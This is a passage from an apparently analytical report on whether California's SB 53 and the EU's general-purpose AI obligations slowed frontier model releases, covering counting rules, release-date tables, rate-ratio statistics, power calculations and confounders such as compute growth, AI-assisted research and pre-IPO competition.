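A fixed threshold would also distort the comparison. If developers release 10 flagships every year but training runs keep growing, 4 of the 10 might exceed the threshold in the first year and 9 in the third. The number of covered releases would more than double while the release cadence stayed the same. An analyst who wants to use the threshold should identify the developers the laws cover, then count all their flagships in both periods, including earlier ones below the threshold.

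The thresholds partly support counting small version changes. SB 53 includes the older model's compute in a newer version's total, so if GPT-5.4 exceeds the threshold, any later version built on it does too, however small the update.

### Did Meta stop releasing frontier models?

Meta is an example of how much one judgement about what counts as a frontier model can affect a company's release rate. SwiftAlerts, in June 2026, and Segreto, in July, both wrote that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. SwiftAlerts therefore put Meta's annual rate at zero.

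Other lists include Meta's Muse models. Meta launched the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026. LM Market Cap shows nine Meta releases in 180 days, and by November 2026 Google Cloud was offering Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and Muse Spark 1.3.

Whether Muse Spark belongs in the count depends on what "frontier" means. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) used the word for a recently released, high-capability general-purpose system, which didn't have to be the best at every task. Muse Spark fits that definition. A stricter analyst might count only models that match the leading ones, but would then have to apply the same standard to Llama 4.

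Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, released one flagship in the year before the GPAI obligations applied and one in the year after, if Muse Spark is counted. Leaving Muse Spark out reduces the second year's count to zero, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the law.

### One rule and the releases it gives

The following rule settles each of these choices in advance:

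- Count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in every period.
- Count a general-purpose text or reasoning model if the developer presents it as the top of its range at launch. Leave out cheaper tiers, coding-only models and separate open-weight models.
- Require a new name or version number, however small the change. A refreshed model under an old name does not count.
- Use the first day on which the public or ordinary paying customers could use the model, including in a preview. Do not count it again when a stable version appears or when access returns after an interruption.
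- Count a family once, when its top model arrives.

The rule gives these releases from August 2024 to November 2026. The last column shows where a reader can check the date, or at least the month, with a dash if there is no such source. One source, *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), lists release months for 44 model versions, checked against the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models.

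| Date | Developer | Model | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2024 | xAI | Grok 2 | Borri and colleagues; Björkegren |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | Borri and colleagues |
| 5 February 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | Borri and colleagues |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Borri and colleagues; Björkegren |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Borri and colleagues; Björkegren |
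| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google; Björkegren |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | Borri and colleagues; Björkegren |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | Björkegren; Epoch AI |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Björkegren |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | Borri and colleagues; Björkegren |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | – |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Borri and colleagues; Björkegren |
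| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Borri and colleagues |
| 17 November 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 | – |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ozer and colleagues (month) |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Borri and colleagues |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Borri and colleagues |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google; Borri and colleagues |
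| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Borri and colleagues |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | – |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | – |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 新智元 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 新智元 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Iacono (month) |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Iacono |
| 16 July 2026 | xAI | Grok 4.5 | Iacono |
| By 21 August 2026 | xAI | Grok 4.6 | Google Cloud |
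| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Axios |
| About 21 September 2026 | xAI | Grok 4.7 | 新智元 |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Meta's announcement |
| 13 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Google |
| By 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Google Cloud |

Even careful lists differ by a few days. Björkegren dates Grok 3 to 19 February 2025, two days later than Borri and colleagues do. Evertune's *AI Model Release Dashboard* lists Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one day earlier than the table does. DemandSphere (2026), whose tracker covers about 40 models, corrected six release dates in a single audit. Such errors hardly affect an annual count unless a release falls close to a dividing date. The closest release here is Opus 4.1, which came out three days after the GPAI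 obligations began to apply.

November 2026 may still lack some launches, so the totals below stop at 31 October.

| Developer | 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 (12 months) | 2 August to 31 December 2025 (5 months) | 1 January to 31 October 2026 (10 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **These three** | **7** | **6** | **11** |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 |
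| xAI | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **All five** | **11** | **7** | **16** |

The three-lab total is more reliable. Meta's and xAI's 2026 figures are minimums, because the table has no dates for the updates that led to Muse Spark 1.3 or for any Grok versions between 4.1 and 4.5.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 7 flagships in the year before the GPAI obligations applied and 11 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase depends on counting point releases. If only whole-number versions count, the total is roughly unchanged, with four in the earlier year (o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4) and three in the later period (Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon).

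Judgements about which models are flagships matter less, but they still affect the count. Including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would raise Anthropic's 2026 total from five to seven. An analyst should publish the list of models with the result so that readers can add or remove models like these and recalculate.

The table can also be used to check for a rush of releases before each law took effect. In total, the five labs released three flagships in the six weeks before the two dates and three in the six weeks after. But this result depends on the length of the window. Five flagships came out between 12 November and 11 December 2025, and three of them fall just outside the six weeks before SB 53 took effect on 1 January. With 50 days on each side of that date, there are five releases before and two after. A split at least that lopsided towards the earlier side would occur by chance about 23% of the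 time, and the holidays fall in the middle of the window, so this is weak evidence that developers hurried to avoid the Californian law.

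## Calculating the change in release rate

A rate ratio is the number of releases per day after a date divided by the number per day before it. A ratio of 1 means the pace stayed the same, 0.9 means it fell by 10%, and 2 means it doubled. Using releases per day lets an analyst compare periods of different lengths.

### A worked example

Segreto's list of flagships has 24 releases in the 365 days of 2025 and 23 in the 197 days from 1 January to 16 July 2026.

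- Rate in 2025: 24 / 365 = 0.066 a day
- Rate in 2026: 23 / 197 = 0.117 a day
- Rate ratio: 0.117 / 0.066 = 1.78

The counts are small, so a few launches more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying ratios that fit the counts reasonably well.

The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from no change. According to a set of statistics teaching notes, *Lecture 2 R demo*, the logarithm of a rate has a standard error of 1/√N, where N is the number of events. To combine two independent standard errors, one adds their squares and takes the square root:

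standard error = √(1/24 + 1/23) = 0.292

The natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.574. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 0.002 to 1.146, which converts back to an interval of 1.00 to 3.15 for the ratio.

The lower limit is so close to 1 that the choice of formula matters. *Comparing incidence rates*, a question on a statistics forum, quotes the same formula from a biostatistics textbook, with the caveat that it works only when the counts are large enough. An exact method avoids the approximation. If the pace had not changed, each of the 47 releases would have had a 197 in 562 chance, or 35%, of falling in the 2026 period. The exact interval contains every rate ratio for which 23 of the 47 releases falling in that period would not be surprising. *Compare Two Crude Rates*, a manual page for the statistics program StatsDirect, also uses an exact interval for rate ratios.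 For Segreto's counts, the interval runs from about 0.96 to 3.3, which includes 1. An analyst could therefore call the acceleration statistically significant using the approximate formula but not the exact method.

Keenable's broader count of ten labs has 84 releases in the 365 days of 2025 and 55 in the first 212 days of 2026, so the ratio of daily release rates is 1.13. The standard error is √(1/84 + 1/55) = 0.173, and the interval runs from 0.80 to 1.58. The larger counts make the interval much narrower, but it still includes changes from a 20% fall to a 58% rise.

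Neither list shows a slowdown from 2025 to 2026. Both use 2025 as the baseline, but the GPAI obligations already applied for the last five months of that year. They also compare all of 2025 with roughly the first half of 2026.

### What the interval assumes

These intervals assume that releases follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. A launch yesterday would then not change the chance of a launch today. If 24 releases are expected in a period, the actual number would typically differ by about five, the square root of 24.

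Labs release models at more regular intervals than a Poisson process would produce. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It released six other flagships in between, the last of which, GPT-6 Astra, became generally available on 8 September 2026, according to DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026). The seven gaps between releases were 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 61 and 70 days. They average 67 days with a standard deviation of 23 days, about a third of the average. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation would equal the average.

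Anthropic's gaps over nearly the same period were 111, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84 and 69 days. The last gap ends with the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The gaps average 66 days, with a standard deviation of 31. The Poisson formula overstates the uncertainty for a lab with a fairly regular schedule.

Across labs the problem is the opposite, because competitors' launches tend to cluster. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 had come out just before Gemini 3, so five flagships appeared within 30 days. DemandSphere recorded six new models from four companies on 21 and 22 September 2026. If one launch prompts another, five releases in a month are not five independent pieces of evidence about the underlying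 pace, and the Poisson formula makes the pooled result look more certain than it is.

### Matching the calendar

Comparing the same months of different years keeps seasonal patterns from being mistaken for effects of a law. None of the five labs on the flagship list released a flagship in January 2026, the first month SB 53 was in effect, but there were no flagship releases in January 2025 either. Comparing January 2026 only with the busy weeks before it would show releases stopping just as the law took effect.

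Matched windows should also be equally long, so the table below compares the twelve months on each side of 2 August 2025 and gives exact intervals. It uses the flagship list plus Grok 4.3 Beta, which Epoch AI dates to 17 April 2026. Adding that model fills part of the gap in xAI's record between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5.

| Developer | 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
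|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.43 to 12 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.54 to 30 |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.07 to 14 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 to 78 |
| xAI | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.13 to 7.5 |
| **OpenAI, Anthropic and Google** | **7** | **14** | **2.0** | **0.76 to 5.9** |
| **All five** | **11** | **18** | **1.6** | **0.73 to 3.8** |

No lab released fewer flagships in the year after the GPAI obligations began to apply. The pooled figure of 1.6 doesn't show that the whole increase came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pooling could also hide a slowdown at one lab if another lab sped up, so analysts should always publish each lab's count.

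The intervals for single labs are so wide that they provide almost no information about whether a lab's pace changed. Even Anthropic's increase from two releases to six is weak evidence of a change under the Poisson assumption. If its pace had not changed, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance 29% of the time. The pooled interval is more useful, but it still ranges from a 27% fall to nearly four times as many releases.

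The releases are clustered, which makes the pooled result slightly less certain. The 29 releases in the table average 1.21 a month over 24 months. February 2025, November 2025 and April 2026 had four each, and eight months had none. The variance of the monthly counts is 1.65, or 1.37 times their average. In a Poisson process, the variance and the average would be equal. A common correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of 1.37, which is 1.17. This widens the approximate pooled interval from 0.77–3.5 to 0.68–3.9. With only 24 months of data, the extra variance could be due to chance, and part of it comes from the faster pace of the second year.

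OpenAI's regular schedule allows a narrower interval. Its three gaps from o1-preview to GPT-5, the company's first flagship after the GPAI obligations began to apply, averaged 110 days, and its next seven averaged 67, a rate ratio of 1.6. If the standard errors are calculated from the actual spread of the gaps, the interval is about 0.8 to 3.2, compared with 0.43 to 12 in the table. But three gaps are too few to measure that spread well.

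Segreto's average gaps between releases for single labs allow a similar calculation, because a lab's release rate is roughly one divided by its average gap. The gaps for 2025 and the first half of 2026 give a ratio of 1.5 for OpenAI and 1.9 for Anthropic.

Impressions of a lab's pace can differ from its release record. In September 2026, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's cadence had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. From January to July, OpenAI had released three flagships and Anthropic four. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra 61 days after GPT-5.6, a slightly shorter gap than its average.

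### The same months of 2025 and 2026

Most of the increase in the twelve-month comparison comes from releases between August and December. Developers released two flagship models from 2 August to 31 December 2024 and seven in the same period of 2025. From January to July, they released nine in 2025 and eleven in 2026.

The January-to-July comparison is the best one for the two laws together, because neither applied during those months in 2025 and both applied throughout them in 2026. Extending it to October adds releases, but the 2025 count then includes three months when the European rules already applied.

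The October totals include two more Meta models that were missing from the flagship list, Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. Evertune (2026) dates these updates to 5 August and 2 September 2026, respectively. It calls version 1.2 coding-focused, so a strict application of the flagship rule might exclude it. The totals for Meta and xAI could still be too low.

| Developer | January to July 2025 | January to July 2026 | January to October 2025 | January to October 2026 |
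|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **All five** | **9** | **11** | **11** | **19** |

The ratio for January to July is 1.2, with an exact interval of 0.46 to 3.3. For January to October it is 1.7, with an interval of 0.78 to 4.0. Meta and xAI account for five of the eight extra releases in the longer comparison. Without these two companies, the ratios are similar, at 1.3 for January to July and 1.4 for January to October.

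Comparing releases over a short window can easily mislead. Google released half as many flagship models in the first seven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. By the end of October, after the release of Gemini 4 Argon, its totals for the two years were equal.

The flagship list gives a pooled ratio between 1.2 and 1.7, depending on the window. An analyst should choose the window before counting, or report the ratio for every window. None of the three comparisons shows a fall in the release rate, but they don't rule one out.

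The laws could have slowed releases even if the ratio is above 1. If releases would otherwise have doubled from 11 to 22 in the year after August 2025, the actual total of 18 would mean the laws reduced releases by 18%.

### How large a slowdown could the counts reveal?

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. The higher the power, the more weight a finding of "no slowdown" deserves.

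Suppose developers would release 24 models in each of two equal windows, but a law cuts the second number by 60%, to about 10, for a total of 34. If the law had no effect, each of the 34 releases would be equally likely to fall in either window. The later window would then have 11 or fewer releases about 3% of the time and 12 or fewer about 6% of the time. Under the usual 5% limit, the analyst therefore needs a count of 11 or fewer to conclude that releases slowed. If the true fall is 60%, the count will be that low about three times in four.

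The chances for smaller effects are much worse:

| True fall in releases | Approximate chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 60% | 76% |

A test with 24 expected releases in each window is therefore reliable only for a fall of about 60% or more. A law that removed 30% of frontier releases would be a serious burden on developers, but this test would miss the fall three times out of four. The flagship list has only 11 releases in its "before" year, so the true fall would have to be about 80% for the test to detect it three times out of four.

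An analyst would need about 1,200 expected releases in each window to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the release rate. At 24 releases a year, each window would have to be 50 years long.

Counting more models makes smaller changes detectable, but still only fairly large ones. With 84 expected releases in each window, as on Keenable's list for 2025, a fall of about 35% would be detected 80% of the time. However, the wider list includes smaller models and labs that the laws may barely affect, and including them would dilute any effect on the frontier developers.

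These figures assume that releases follow a Poisson process and that nothing else changed between the windows. Clustered releases lower the power further, but regular schedules raise it, which is another reason to study the gaps between each lab's releases as well as the pooled count.

### Why a fixed delay barely changes the rate

Lack of data is one problem, but even with perfect data, a fixed delay would barely change the release rate, as in the earlier example of a developer with 60-day gaps.

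Suppose a law takes effect on day T, and every release due after that comes *d* days late. Take two releases that were due on days *a* and *b*:

- If both were due before T, the gap between them is still *b* − *a*.
- If both were due after T, the gap is (*b* + *d*) − (*a* + *d*), which is again *b* − *a*.
- If *a* was before T and *b* after it, the gap grows to *b* − *a* + *d*.

Only the gap that spans the date gets longer.

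The count changes just as little. In a window of W days that starts at T, the delay pushes out only the releases that were due in the last *d* days. If releases come at a steady rate, the share lost is

*d* / W

A two-week delay removes 14/365 of a year's releases, or 3.8%. In a window from January to July, it removes 14/212, or 6.6%. For the 18 flagships released between August 2025 and August 2026, a 3.8% loss is about 0.7 of a release.

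The actual release dates are stronger evidence of this. If all 18 releases had come out two weeks later, they would still fall inside the window, because the last, Grok 4.5, came out on 16 July 2026. A further delay of 30 days would move Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6, or 11% of the total, outside the window. The formula predicts 8% because it assumes releases are evenly spread.

Even this small loss disappears in the second year after the law if the release rate is steady. The window again loses the releases due in its last *d* days, but it gains the same number that slipped from the end of the first year. If the underlying rate is doubling every year, the count stays about 2.6% lower than it would have been without the law, because each year's releases follow a schedule that is two weeks out of date.

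A delay caused by a law should lengthen only the gap between a lab's last release before the law took effect and its first release after. OpenAI's gap across 2 August 2025, from o3 to GPT-5, was 113 days, and its previous two gaps were 168 and 48 days. An analyst could not detect a two-week delay against that much variation, and each lab has only one gap that spans the date each law took effect.

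One would expect an unchanged release rate whether the laws delayed every launch by two weeks or delayed none. To measure the delay, an analyst would need to compare the date each model was ready with the date it was released.

### When preparation is the bottleneck

The derivation fails if preparing models for release limits a lab's pace, because the time the law adds to each launch then accumulates from one release to the next.

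Suppose a lab finishes training a new flagship model every 67 days, OpenAI's recent average, and one team prepares the models for release one at a time. If the team needs 40 days per model, a law that adds 14 days raises this to 54. The team still finishes before the next model arrives, so every release comes two weeks later but the rate stays the same. If the team already needs 60 days, the law raises this to 74. Models then queue, the gap between releases becomes 74 days, and the rate falls by about 10%.

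The effect of the same 14 extra days therefore depends on how much slack the team has. A lab that releases models more often has less slack unless it also prepares them faster or enlarges the team. An extra 14 days that fit easily into a 100-day release cycle may not fit into a 30-day one.

Anthropic's launches suggest that preparation was not holding back every release. It launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 12 days apart, when both laws applied. Later that year it launched the three Claude 5.5 models in just over two weeks. Either the company can prepare a model in about a week, or it prepares several at once. In both cases, a queue with one slow team at the end poorly describes how the company works.

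Some of the work also carries over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July, the day the model came out, and describes evaluations from before deployment. The company argued that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A lab can't rely on such a comparison when a new model is clearly more capable than any earlier one, so testing is most likely to delay the most important releases.

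Testing can also lead a company to cancel a release, which affects the count differently from a delay. DemandSphere noted an unconfirmed report that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after concerns in internal testing. If the report is right, OpenAI's count for the year is one flagship lower than it would have been. But OpenAI might have cancelled the model without either law, and a release list would look the same if the company had never planned the model.

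## Separating the laws from compute growth and other causes

The laws could have slowed releases even though the pace rose after they took effect, because releases were already speeding up before August 2025. Segreto counted 8 flagships from mid-March to December 2023, 12 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. The daily rate therefore rose 20% in 2024 and doubled in 2025. If it would have doubled again without the laws, then the 78% rise in early 2026 was smaller than it would otherwise have been.

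A confounder is something other than the law that changed over the same period and also affects release cadence. Confounders that speed up releases hide any slowdown the law caused, and those that slow releases can be mistaken for one. An analyst can account for steady growth by treating it as part of the earlier trend, but that doesn't work for a change that came in the same months as the law.

### Projecting the earlier trend

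An interrupted time series projects the earlier trend past a date and compares it with what happened. For monthly counts of releases, a common version is

log(expected releases in month *t*) = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D* + *d*·*D*·(*t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the date the law begins to apply, and *D* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The four unknowns are:

- *a*, the level at the start
- *b*, the slope, or how fast releases were growing before the law
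- *c*, the jump in level on the date itself
- *d*, the change in slope afterwards

Because the model uses logarithms, a constant slope means constant percentage growth. A law that removed a fixed share of releases would make *c* negative. If the law's burden grew with each new model, *d* would be negative as well.

The table shows the results of fitting this model to the five labs' monthly counts from the flagship list for the twelve months on each side of 2 August 2025. The ranges are rough because they rely on the Poisson assumption and a large-sample formula.

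| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year before the date | 2.0 times | 0.25 to 16 times |
| Level just after the date, relative to just before | 0.91 | 0.21 to 4.0 |
| Growth per year after the date | 1.7 times | 0.33 to 8.4 times |
| Growth after, relative to growth before | 0.83 | 0.06 to 12 |

The ranges don't support the conclusion that the GPAI obligations cut releases at once and then slowed their growth. The middle column shows an immediate fall of 9%, but the range runs from a 79% fall to a fourfold rise.

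The projection has the same problem. Continuing the earlier trend gives 22 releases in the following year, but there were 18, a shortfall of 18%. Without Grok 2, which xAI released in August 2024 and which was the first release in the earlier year, the fitted growth rises from 2 times a year to almost 4, the projection rises to about 39 releases, and the shortfall rises to 53%. An estimate of a European law's effect a year later shouldn't depend so heavily on one model.

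Annual totals are no better, because Segreto's list gives only four, for 2023 to 2026, and the model has four unknowns. Only one total falls wholly after August 2025, and one point can't distinguish a jump in level from a change in slope. Epoch AI had a similar problem in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. For one of its measures, it had only about a year of data from before the change it was looking for, which left "limited statistical power to detect a break".

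With so few releases, an analyst can usefully estimate at most one average release rate before the date and one after it. The analyst then has to assume the trend.

### The quiet month of January

Another weakness of the fitted trend is that it may be partly seasonal. The five labs released no flagships from October 2024 to January 2025 and eight from February to May 2025. A quiet winter followed by a busy spring appears as growth in a model fitted to only those twelve months. The labs again released eight from February to May 2026, when both laws applied.

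January is the month most likely to mislead someone studying SB 53, because the flagship list has no releases in January of either 2025 or 2026. OpenAI also released no models in Codex, its separate coding line, in January 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* dates the previous Codex release to 18 December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February.

No new US flagship came out in January 2024, 2025 or 2026, and SB 53 was in effect only in the last of these. In January 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4 Turbo but kept the name, so the update doesn't count under the flagship rule, and Google didn't open Gemini Ultra to paying customers until 8 February. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January 2025, but it was a cheaper tier and doesn't count either.

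The gap would be weak evidence even without the earlier years. The five labs released five flagships in November and December 2025. If five releases fell at random over the 92 days from November to January, all five would land in the first two months about 13% of the time.

The changing date of Lunar New Year could distort year-over-year comparisons that include Chinese labs. 新智元 reported that four Chinese developers released flagship models in the week before the holiday in 2026, when it fell on 17 February. In 2025 it fell on 29 January, and DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. Comparing the two Januaries could therefore make Chinese labs appear to have slowed down when they had only timed their releases around the holiday.

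Summer holidays may also affect release timing around the two European dates, since the obligations and their enforcement both begin at the start of August. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly attributed a burst of releases to people returning from summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese report on a CNBC story.

An interrupted time series can include a separate term for each calendar month, but that adds 11 unknowns to the original four, and the two years around August 2025 contain only 29 releases. Comparing the same calendar months before and after is simpler, but it does not account for the trend.

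### More computing power

Labs need computing power to train models, test them and run them for customers. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much more than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Labs run their own models heavily during reinforcement learning and evaluation, so this extra capacity could plausibly shorten the work before a launch.

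More computing power doesn't necessarily lead to more releases, though. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a lab's total capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year while each new flagship takes five times as much compute to train, the same share of that capacity is enough for only about half as many training runs. The lab could release fewer models, or build more of its new versions on a model it has already trained.

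The global supply of chips grew fairly steadily through the dates both laws took effect, so it is more a part of the earlier trend than a sudden break. A single lab's supply grows less smoothly because a large data centre adds capacity in one step. Epoch AI's dated record of the largest data centres shows the top capacity rising to the equivalent of 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips on 23 June 2025, at a site listed under Anthropic and Amazon. The GPAI obligations began to apply less than six weeks later. Anthropic released two flagships in the year before the obligations and six in the year after. The data centre can't be shown to have caused that increase, but it is a far more natural explanation than a disclosure law, and it could easily have hidden a small slowdown caused by the law.

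Compute could also bias the comparison the other way. The computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, but that growth slowed sharply before either law applied. If releases follow chip sales by a year or two, growth in releases would have weakened in 2025 and 2026 even without the laws, and an analyst could wrongly blame the laws. It is unclear whether the slowdown continued after 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that the evidence for it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

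### AI-assisted research

Labs increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. 新智元 reported that the share was 12% in May and 22% in July. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

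To build the measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was grading its own contribution, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

AI could also lead a quarter of the tasks without making them a quarter faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By August, its Risk Report said AI had made research significantly faster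 overall, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That estimate is the most relevant here because a release depends on the whole research process, not just on how quickly each person writes code.

The share of work that Claude led was below 1% in February 2026 and reached 26% by August, so almost all of the increase came in the first eight months after SB 53 took effect on 1 January. Earlier trends could not have predicted this increase. If it sped up releases, comparing release cadence before and after the law took effect would understate how much the law slowed them.

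However, it can't explain the earlier acceleration. According to Segreto's figures, Anthropic's average gap between flagships had already halved in 2025. Simpler kinds of AI help may have contributed to that. Claude's share of the code Anthropic merged rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026.

The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued in June that if AI could improve itself even in a limited way, labs should be releasing products and models faster. He said this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts tested the claim and found that Anthropic's annual release rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Releases from the other three labs it followed did not accelerate steadily.

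On the flagship list, the pattern had weakened by October, when Meta and xAI accounted for most of the year's extra releases. Mollick may still be right about why the first two labs sped up.

SwiftAlerts also raised the main objection to inferring a cause from a release curve, calling cadence "a proxy, not proof". More funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could also make the curve steeper. The objection applies equally to claims about the laws, so if the curve had flattened in January 2026, that alone would not have shown that SB 53 was the cause.

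### Smaller, more frequent updates

The table divides the five labs' flagship releases into new generations, such as GPT-5 and Muse Spark, and point releases, such as GPT-5.1. This split shows how much of the acceleration comes from the switch to smaller, more frequent updates.

| Type of release | 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New generation | 8 | 4 |
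| Point release | 3 | 14 |
| **All flagships** | **11** | **18** |

The whole increase came from point releases, while new generations fell from eight to four. Neither the higher total nor that fall is strong evidence for or against the laws. If the underlying rate of new generations had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

The switch to smaller, more frequent updates gives a little evidence about the burden of paperwork. Labs could have combined updates to prepare fewer reports, but they did the opposite. The burden of preparing a report therefore can't have outweighed the benefit of releasing small updates often, though there could still have been some burden.

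While labs are switching to smaller, more frequent releases, the switch raises the number of releases after the laws, so ignoring it hides any slowdown the laws cause. Once labs have switched, the bias can reverse. A lab that goes from 2 releases a year to 6 by splitting up its updates has tripled its count, but it can't keep tripling it that way. Growth then slows even if nothing else changes, and an analyst who projects the earlier growth would find a shortfall that no law caused.

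### Competition before stock market listings

Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public in 2026, which gave them an extra reason to appear ahead. In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models or updates. IT之家 reported that Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC the timing was no coincidence and that developers wanted to show customers they were advancing at least as fast as their rivals. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the AI finance startup Farsight, said companies can pick up clues about their rivals' plans, for example by watching how much cloud computing capacity is available.

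OpenAI was behind Anthropic in annualised revenue, at about $40 billion compared with more than $65 billion, according to TIME magazine figures cited in 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). Altman told the magazine that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

The evidence for this confounder consists mostly of what executives and observers said about motives, so nobody can reliably measure its effect. Competition was also strong before the laws. Segreto argued that any lab that slows down soon loses revenue to its rivals, which would have been true in 2024 as well. The approaching listings added new pressure in 2026, when both laws already applied. That pressure would raise the number of releases counted after the laws and hide any slowdown the laws caused.

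A company going public could also release models before its listing that it would otherwise have released in the months after. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. If it releases fewer flagship models in early 2027, an analyst should consider that explanation before attributing the drop to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January.

### Causes that slow releases

Other changes after the laws took effect, such as a shortage of computing power, could also have slowed releases. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A lab with too few chips might have to choose between serving existing customers and training or testing its next model. It might also hold back a finished flagship model because it couldn't serve everyone who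 wanted to use it. Computing power can therefore bias the result in either direction, depending on whether a lab has plenty of it.

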